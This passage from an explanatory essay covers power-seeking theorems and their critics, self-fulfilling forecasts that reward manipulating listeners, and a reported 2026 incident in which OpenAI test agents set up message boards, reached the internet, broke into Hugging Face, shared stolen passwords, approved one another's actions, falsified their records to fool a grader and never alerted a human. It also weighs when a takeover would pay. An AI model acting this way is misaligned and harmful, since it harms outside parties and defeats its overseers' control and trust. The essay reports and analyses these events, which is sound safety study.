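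Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. Their model is also simplified. Its regions have sharp borders, while real smoke and water spread between places. The agent is not part of the universe it acts on. Only the final state counts, so flattening a town and rebuilding it before the last step would score the same as never touching it.

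Two further assumptions matter more for the dispute. The first is that the agent is indifferent to the town. The theorems show what follows from this indifference but do not measure how likely developers are to build an indifferent machine. The second is that the agent chooses among plans that are certain to work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they are describing what it would do "assuming it could find some way to do it".

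### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of this line of argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis and later uses of it tend to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
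- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad uses money to illustrate the difference between finding something useful and pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money and power, but very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks that, for most of us, expecting to fail is not the only reason.

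The sums above show where the claims differ. More computers would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.9999, which is Goal Realization and is hard to deny. But the machine takes them only if 0.0099 exceeds $\lambda c$. For a catastrophe, $\lambda c$ has to stay below that gain even when $c$ includes the loss of everything people care about. In the Riemann story, this condition is met because $\lambda$ is zero.

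Thorstad does not deny that developers will build systems with somewhat wrong goals. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would be no cause for worry. He describes two faults that would be serious enough to worry about. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too little weight to people losing control, so $\lambda$ is too small. In *rapid swamping*, the system values some other goal so highly that reachable amounts of it outweigh the loss. The paperclip machine could have the second fault. A machine scored on a probability could have it only if the loss counted for less than 1.

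Thorstad finds little evidence that faults will become that severe. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an agent to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and when they moved it to new surroundings, it cut down the forest. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that broader training narrows the range of errors. He also told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

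This answer is good evidence that GPT-4o understood which aims the instruction had left out, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to carry out such a plan, because GPT-4o had nothing to gain from a different reply. Still, the Riemann story depends on a machine that turns an instruction directly into a score that counts nothing else, and GPT-4o does not behave like one.

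### What the theorems assume about designers

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five problems with the mathematical results. One is that the theorems largely leave out the people who build the systems. This omission is clearest in a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treats power as the ability to reach valuable states and concludes that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does best by keeping its options open.

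Suppose a machine can reach nine possible futures if it stays on, but only one if it is off from the start. If each of the ten futures is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. This follows from the number of futures each choice leaves open, whatever those futures contain.

But developers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and the theorem shows at most that they should use some judgement. He also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, which suggests that if we assume little about designers, we have reason to expect only a few instrumental goals. These are keeping options open, keeping current goals and leaving less to chance, and they don't include seizing power over humanity.

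A defender can accept this and still think the theorems useful. They replace the question "why would a machine want power?" with "what in this machine's goal stops it?", which a developer ought to be able to answer. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't settle whether the answer is easy to find. He thinks some of the threats they describe have simple technical fixes, and that anyone who expects other threats to take their place has to argue for that. Adding $\lambda c$ to the score looks like a simple fix, and it works in the sums above because we chose the value of $c$. Developers would have to measure $c$, and the difficulty of measuring it is the main problem with impact penalties.

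Thorstad also discusses the complaint, which he traces partly to Loosemore, that the machine in these arguments is both very wise and very foolish. The Riemann machine understands the reasons against a takeover and lacks only a motive to act on them. Thorstad answers that this lack of motive also has to be argued for, because a system would disempower everyone only if its motivation were severely deficient, well beyond the ordinary imperfections of people.

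Thorstad also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's premise, if true, might establish that a catastrophe would happen, but mostly because of the trade-offs it builds in. Any agent that adds up values across regions will sacrifice one region for a larger gain in another. This trade-off is a familiar issue in ethics, and the usefulness of resources adds little to it.

This criticism seems fair, but it doesn't refute the narrower argument. A powerful machine whose only goal is to raise the probability of a correct answer has a reason to take whatever raises it. Thorstad's examples of restraint, including his own restraint about banks, all involve agents with other values. He argues that nobody has shown that advanced systems will lack such values to the necessary degree, but he doesn't show that they will have them.

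### Plans that are feasible and cheap

An extreme plan also has to work. The Riemann machine's owners would resist a takeover, and if the takeover failed they would presumably switch the machine off before it could answer. Let $r$ be the chance that the takeover succeeds. Even with no weight on harm, the takeover now wins only if

$$0.9999\,r > 0.99$$

which means that $r$ has to be above about 0.990. A maximiser that was 98% sure of defeating the human race would leave it alone and settle for its 0.99. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for the other cases:

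| Extreme plan | Chance of a correct answer without it | Chance if it works | How likely it must be to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over computers when the answer is nearly certain | 99% | 99.99% | Above 99.0% |
| Disable the off switch | 94.05% | 99% | Above 95% |
| Take over computers when the question is very hard | 1% | 99.99% | Above 1.0% |

Hard questions are the worrying case, because a machine that expects to fail by ordinary means has very little to lose and might attempt a takeover even if the attempt would probably fail. People would then have a good chance of stopping it and learning that something was wrong. A machine that is nearly certain of its answer will attempt a takeover only if it is nearly certain to succeed, so people may get no warning from a failed attempt.

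Delay also counts against grand projects. Suppose the answer loses 1% of its value for each month that people have to wait. A takeover that adds a month then scores 0.9999 × 0.99, or about 0.9899, slightly less than the 0.99 available immediately. Turning the solar system into computers would take much longer than a month. A deadline of Friday would rule out most projects on that scale, as long as the deadline is part of the machine's objective and not only something its user mentioned.

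These drawbacks make the extreme plan less likely for the systems that people are about to build, and are a good reason to expect those systems to gather resources in ordinary ways, such as renting more computing time. They are less reassuring about a system far more capable than its owners, because greater ability raises $r$, shortens the delay, and makes force easier relative to trade. The argument from convergent instrumental goals is therefore strongest for these highly capable systems, about which we have the least evidence.

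### The proof of November 2026

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at settling the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 helper programs, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

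It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result by raising the lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It then had its helpers search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and it recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

Claude behaved in almost the opposite way to the machine in the story. At first it doubted that it could make meaningful progress, and Sumner's main contribution was to send messages such as "keep going". A maximiser that valued only the proof would not have needed encouragement.

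On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. They released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's main mathematical library, certified the proof in a joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

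In his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards the right general setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. They worked from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Other researchers at Anthropic soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 2 December, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of the central argument.

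A mathematician and Claude proved the hypothesis in about six weeks, without turning the solar system into computers. This counts against reading Minsky's example as a forecast of how much computing power a proof would need, or of how any machine able to find one would behave. But Minsky and Bostrom were arguing that a machine with no other concern would prefer more computers to fewer, however many it already had, not that the proof required a solar system. Claude has other concerns, so its success doesn't test their argument.

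The checking of the proof does show how much a stopping point matters. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. Understanding AI points out that the proof could still be wrong if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. An unlimited maximiser would treat that remaining doubt as a reason to build more computers. For a machine with even a little concern for harm, easy checking removes most of the reason to take over. If the checks leave one chance in a billion of a mistake, no takeover can gain more than a billionth, so $\lambda c$ only has to exceed that. But the checks help only once there is a proof to check. During the failed attempt in the summer, when success looked unlikely, extra computers would have been worth far more.

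Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the proof. He called the hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI considers this possible but notes that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a system could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views are about what AI systems can do, and so about how large $r$ might become. The proof is some evidence about $r$, but almost none about $\lambda$.

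## How rewarding accuracy can reward changing the world or the listener

An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, can still change the world through the people who act on its answers. It could not seize computers or disable its off switch, as the Riemann machine does, so building one is an obvious precaution. In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky writes that someone proposes this every now and then, usually adding that such a machine would not need any goals.

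### Whether answering questions takes a goal

Yudkowsky replies that finding answers is itself goal-directed work. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they wanted anything, but they could answer only because they had bought the watch and learned as an infant to turn their head. A superintelligent oracle would have to decide what to learn, choose methods for solving problems, improve its own code, and find a right answer among an enormous number of wrong ones. Yudkowsky thinks a process powerful enough to do this is dangerous unless it shares our values. In his most extreme example, the oracle fills the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions", which it can answer quickly and with little effort.

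This reply confuses two kinds of search. A pocket calculator picks one right answer out of billions without preferring any state of the world. A trained weather model is similar. During training, an algorithm searched for settings that fitted old weather records, but the finished model turns today's measurements into tomorrow's forecast by fixed steps. Neither machine compares plans, so neither would choose one that involves tiny users.

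The reply does hold for a system that chooses its steps based on their expected consequences, if it can take steps that affect the world. A chatbot that decides which web pages to read before it answers already does this on a very small scale. An oracle therefore has the Riemann machine's reason to acquire more computers only if developers build or train it to plan this way.

Another argument in the essay applies even to an oracle that makes no plans. An oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers has no reason to warn anyone about them. The engineer might ask for the cheapest way to stop her bridge swaying in a light breeze, and the oracle might correctly name a method that would make the bridge collapse in a storm. She would learn of the danger beforehand only if she thought to ask about storms.

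Yudkowsky also discusses a proposed fix, an infinite penalty for any effect on the world except through the oracle's answers. Every plan would incur the same infinite penalty, because even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. The goal would therefore give the oracle no way to choose between plans.

### A forecast that ruins a bank

Giving an answer can help make it true or false. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of high inflation changes what people buy. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues introduced the concept for predictive models, and the term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances that perform an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

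Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 0.2, a few depositors take their money out, and the chance of failure is 0.2. If it announces 0.99, depositors panic, and the chance becomes 0.99. Both forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that over many repeats of the month, the bank would fail as often as predicted.

The developers score the system by squared error, also known as the Brier score. If it announces $p$, it loses $(1-p)^2$ points when the bank fails and $p^2$ when the bank survives. For a calibrated forecast, the expected loss is

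$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. A system that minimises its expected loss therefore announces 0.99 and ruins the bank. It has not lied or misread anything, because the chance is 0.99 once the forecast is out. The fault is in the design, since the developers wanted to know how the bank was doing but chose a score that the system could improve by destroying the bank.

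The score rewards certainty in either direction, not ruin as such. If a forecast of 0.01 would calm everyone down and so come true, it would have the same expected loss of 0.0099, and a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.005 would have an even lower one. But it is often easier to make sure that something fails than to rule out everything that could go wrong with it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the worst case, taken from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

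### Why a good scoring rule stops working

The Brier score is popular because it normally makes honesty the best policy. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes that the chance is $q$ expects to do best by announcing $q$, and worse by announcing anything else. Under squared error, the expected loss from announcing $p$ is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. If the announcement can't affect $q$, the forecaster can reduce its loss only by moving $p$ closer to $q$. But if announcing $p$ changes the chance to $f(p)$, the expected loss becomes

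$$(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p))$$

Now the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable, and it may pay to accept some error in return.

This happens in a bank example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They suppose that after a forecast of $p$, the chance of a bank run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

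Three forecasts come true exactly as announced: 10%, 60% and 90%. With the Brier score, none of them is the best choice.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain. This announcement causes a run almost every time, so it is only slightly false. In the simpler example, the system also ruined the bank, but its forecast was true.

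Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Using a different model, Chan had already found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that strictly proper scores can reward forecasters for manipulating events.

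How much this matters depends on how strongly the announcement influences the outcome. Suppose the honest forecast is 60% and each extra percentage point in the announcement raises the actual chance by 0.2 points. The announcement that scores best under squared error is then about 63%, and the actual chance is about 61%, a difference most users would never notice. If each extra point raises the actual chance by 0.5 points, the best-scoring announcement is 100%, but the actual chance is only 80%.

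Developers could try a different score. For events with two possible outcomes, some strictly proper scores keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as developers like, provided they know a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. But these scores make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. When more than one forecast would be honest, they also always give the top score to the highest or the lowest, which could still be the one that causes the bank run. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as developers like.

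In all these results, the forecaster knows how its announcement will affect the event and chooses the announcement that scores best once that effect is included. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) attributes the problem to the forecaster's agency rather than to influence alone, since people consult an oracle precisely in order to be influenced by it. He argues that many different forecasts may hold true once announced, and a forecaster with a reason to prefer one of them can steer events by choosing it.

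### Why ordinary training may not teach this

Most training doesn't reward a model for changing the world or the listener. If developers train the bank forecaster on records of past bank failures, its forecasts can't change whether those banks failed, so it can reduce its loss only by fitting the records better.

Even a model that learns from the results of its own published forecasts need not learn to exploit its influence. The rate at which the expected loss changes as the forecast rises is

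$$2\,(p-f(p)) + (1-2p)\,f'(p)$$

where $f'(p)$ is how strongly the forecast moves the actual chance. The usual training step takes the forecast that the model made and the outcome that followed, treats the outcome as fixed, and nudges the forecast towards it. On average this follows only the first part of the formula, which is zero whenever the forecast is honest. The second part is the incentive to influence the event, and the training step leaves it out.

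But a model without the incentive can still cause the same harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the forecast of a model trained in small steps of this kind drifts towards 10% if it starts below 60%, and towards 90% if it starts above. The model might settle on a forecast that causes bank runs just because of where it started. This is less worrying than a system that searches for such forecasts, because the model doesn't get better at causing runs as it becomes more capable, though any run it did cause would be just as bad for depositors.

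The incentive can return when developers choose between models by how their forecasts turned out. Suppose a company trains ten versions of the forecaster in the ordinary way, publishes each version's forecasts in a different city, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. A version that announces a probability of 0.99 and starts a panic has an expected loss of 0.0099, against 0.16 for a version that announces 0.2. The company would therefore tend to keep a version that ruins banks, even if no version was trying to. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that this kind of selection would create pressure to steer the world.

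Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested the effect in very small models. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next round, and so easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad forecast to make later rounds easier.

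A second test offered a choice that lowered the immediate reward but raised the reward on the next step. It used Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, set to count only the immediate reward. Although there was no population to select from, the model kept making that choice in three of five runs. Setting a learning algorithm to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the model it produces will behave as if they don't matter.

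Hudson lists two routes that don't depend on selecting between models after release. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Or a model trained entirely on the past might behave differently once it is in use and can infer that people will read its forecasts. The rules "announce what is likely" and "announce what will score best once announced" give identical answers about banks that failed years ago, so training scores can't distinguish them, just as they couldn't distinguish the two reporters in the vault. A very capable model could infer that self-fulfilling forecasts exist without any examples in its training data.

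Nobody has good evidence about how often training produces the second kind of forecaster. This matters for Scientist AI, a current version of the question-only proposal. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a predictor that can forecast how an action would change the world but is not rewarded in training for causing that change. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that the design's ideal end point is honest, but it treats the risk that training could produce dangerous predictors along the way as a separate question.

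### Influence on the person who asks

The bank forecast influences the public, but an oracle more directly influences the person asking. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

Advice is especially difficult because its purpose is to change what someone does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of a Covid outbreak above one half. In their simplified case, distancing always prevents the outbreak and doing nothing always allows it, so any forecast that gives just one probability is wrong. A pair of forecasts can be right if one predicts no outbreak with distancing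 and the other predicts an outbreak without it.

Such pairs can reward the system for answering falsely. Hudson describes an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that fits the engineer's case. Suppose she is choosing between two repairs, the first with a 50% chance of holding and the second with 25%, and will pick whichever the system rates higher. If the system answers honestly, she picks the first, and the system's expected loss under squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it says that the first repair has only a 20% chance, she picks the second, and its expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The worse repair is easier to forecast because it will probably fail.

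The system has lied about the first repair, but its score doesn't suffer because she never tries that repair, so nobody finds out how it would have gone. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster and a score that treats all outcomes alike, she can't be sure of identifying and taking the best option. A score could solve this by rewarding the system for outcomes she likes, but then somebody has to write down what she likes, which a question-only machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

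A system rewarded for its average accuracy over many questions could also gain by changing what people ask. Suppose it answers 60% of hard questions correctly and 98% of easy ones, and people ask equal numbers of each, so its average is 79%. If it answers the hard questions at such tedious length that people mostly stop asking them, and nine in ten questions are then easy, its average rises to 94.2% without any improvement in its answers. Yudkowsky's tiny users are an extreme case of this. A system that counted only the current question would gain nothing by doing this, although the Q-learning result suggests that developers should check whether a system really does count only the current question.

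It could also make people more predictable. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which a model predicted what readers would click. The simulation assumed that seeing an article makes a reader more interested in its topic, and that readers who dislike what they see tend to leave. Population-based training produced accurate models sooner than ordinary training, but readers' interests also drifted further. This is a toy simulation, but it is worrying that the extra drift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate.

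None of this requires false statements. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her bridge is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The system has eight inspection findings, all true. Four are alarming, and each should double the odds. Four are reassuring, and each should halve them. If it reports all eight, they cancel out and she stays at 10%. If it reports only the four alarming ones, the odds become

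$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^4 = \frac{16}{9}$$

which is a probability of 64%. She closes the bridge. That suits a system that has to forecast next year's traffic, since a closed bridge carries none.

The system's statements were all true and it believed them all, so it was both truthful and honest by the definitions of Evans and colleagues, which apply to one statement at a time. The four findings mislead the engineer only if she takes them for a fair sample, and she can defend herself by asking what evidence points the other way. The system would then have to give her the reassuring findings, evade the question or lie. This defence is weaker against a system that understands her well enough to predict which questions she won't ask.

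### What experiments show about language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a language model will choose a self-fulfilling forecast because it scores better. The direct evidence comes from much smaller models. It includes the tests by Krueger and colleagues and an experiment by Hudson, in which models trained in a toy environment that rewarded manipulation learned to manipulate.

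Language models could have more influence on events if they make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' mistakes tended to match, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two. If human forecasters err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out. But depositors who consulted different chatbots about the same bank might all get the same mistaken warning on the same day, which could contribute to a bank run because a run needs many people to panic at once. Spiro did not test whether a model would issue such a warning to improve its score.

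The nearest thing to a real case is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, whose training partly rewarded answers for pleasing users. Krueger and colleagues had warned that a system trained on human feedback could do better by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. GPT-4o used the simpler method of flattering users, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that it had learned to change what they wanted.

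## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026 when a task was hard

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Agents can act directly, and by 2026 companies were letting some of them work for days at a time. An agent that does harm may have misread the request, understood it but blundered, or understood both the request and its limits and overreached anyway. A clearer instruction would help only in the first case.

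### A security test that reached another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent got a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string of characters, which would prove that the break-in had worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, with no access to the internet or to each other.

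Agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for anything that would help them pass. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No person had directed them to do this.

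Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

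Before these findings came out, AI executives pressed OpenAI for details. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was "How did it rationalize its behavior?" The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which provides unusually direct evidence on that question.

### What the agents wrote about the limits

The instructions left little room for misunderstanding. Each agent was told to use a specific weakness in a specific program and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

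Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents refused. One looked at the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out.

Some agents made odd judgments about which actions were acceptable. One asked the other agents for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that found working Hugging Face passwords online and posted them for everyone to use.

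None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six cases, in all the records they had, of an agent considering it. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, though they had not looked for a way.

The closest case to a misreading was about who could give permission. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote that it should not do real harm there, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived and carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, so they may have learned to treat such messages as instructions. But the first agent had just written that its task did not extend to Hugging Face,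 so it had understood the original request.

The evidence that agents knowingly crossed a limit is good, but it does not show how many did. METR's checks on whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended covered samples of only 10 to 30 records. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to review, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

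They also could not run the research model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

### A false belief about the grader

Many of the agents already had the right answer when they attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out the secret strings from public material about the test, without breaking into the programs. They could have submitted the strings, but they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a grader that also checks how an agent got the string, and they expected to fail that check.

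OpenAI's version of the grader checked only for the right string, so agents that kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding it could not raise their scores that way.

The agents understood that they had been told to break in by a particular route, but they misunderstood the objective, which rewarded submitting the string however they got it. They thought the objective also required that route, and looked for a way to satisfy the grader without doing what it was supposed to check. If they had known that the string was enough, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. They could still have cheated by submitting the string for full marks without carrying out the break-in.

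Early press accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR's investigators think learning about the grader was the more important motive. Of the 100 agents they looked at from the busiest time for joining, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

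Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to make illegitimate answers look legitimate. About 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small tests. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed fooling the automated grader, and only rarely fooling people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications.

### Why hard tasks mattered

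Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The chance that a given task came up was therefore much higher if no model had solved it before:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents could not succeed honestly on the impossible tasks, and they rarely gave up.

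This fits the earlier calculation for the Riemann machine, in which a machine has the most to gain from an extreme plan when it expects to fail by ordinary means. One agent made a similar calculation about a trick to improve its chance of passing. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases but might have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its task, and it decided not to use the trick.

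Other agents behaved less like maximisers of their own scores. They volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the rest could learn more about the grader. Some of them thought they had already ruined their chances. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed hardly any free-riding. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected passwords and access because the group might find them useful. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted instrumental goals of this kind, although here the agents often pursued them for the group.

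### How training may have taught the agents to cheat

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the builders did not intend. A standard example is the boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI considers reward hacking one of four causes of the incident. The others are that agents persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

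OpenAI found signs of all this in earlier training. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original through a flaw in the test, copied it and earned a high reward. It had briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and training then reinforced this behaviour. If that is where the July behaviour came from, much of the fault lay in the training design, because the model had learned to do what its objective rewarded.

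OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed", which seems right. The company found the increase while reviewing its training records after the incident, and it has not reported training a similar model without those rewards to see whether it would behave differently.

The tendency also appeared outside security tests. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent got a spreadsheet task with links to files it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get around the restriction and failed. Four days later, an agent on a similar task left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon began leaving notes too.

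In an earlier report, also from May, METR found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Mistakes in OpenAI's training therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless other companies made similar ones, which is quite possible.

### How much of the blame belongs to OpenAI

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Renato Marinho, a security researcher at Morphus Labs, urged people not to conclude that "the sky is falling". The Register, a technology news site, reported his argument that the models had no guardrails because OpenAI wanted none, and added that models will attack if they are built to.

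Later tests by OpenAI support part of this argument. When OpenAI ran the security test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven agents out of 700. One of them could still have started the main message board, since that took only one agent's note, but with so few others willing to join in, the note might have gone unanswered.

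OpenAI also had systems to monitor models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had other warnings. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board within two days.

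OpenAI's handling of the incident also drew criticism. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer, by contrast, argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

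Missing safeguards explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they tried. The Register's point about attack models doesn't explain it either, because nobody had told the agent with the spreadsheet to attack anything. The hundredfold drop suggests that the tendency depends heavily on an agent's surroundings rather than on a fixed desire to break out. The incident is also a reason not to rely on the kind of testing that critics expect to filter out faults, because people noticed the behaviour in May and the tests went ahead anyway.

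### An outage with a disputed cause

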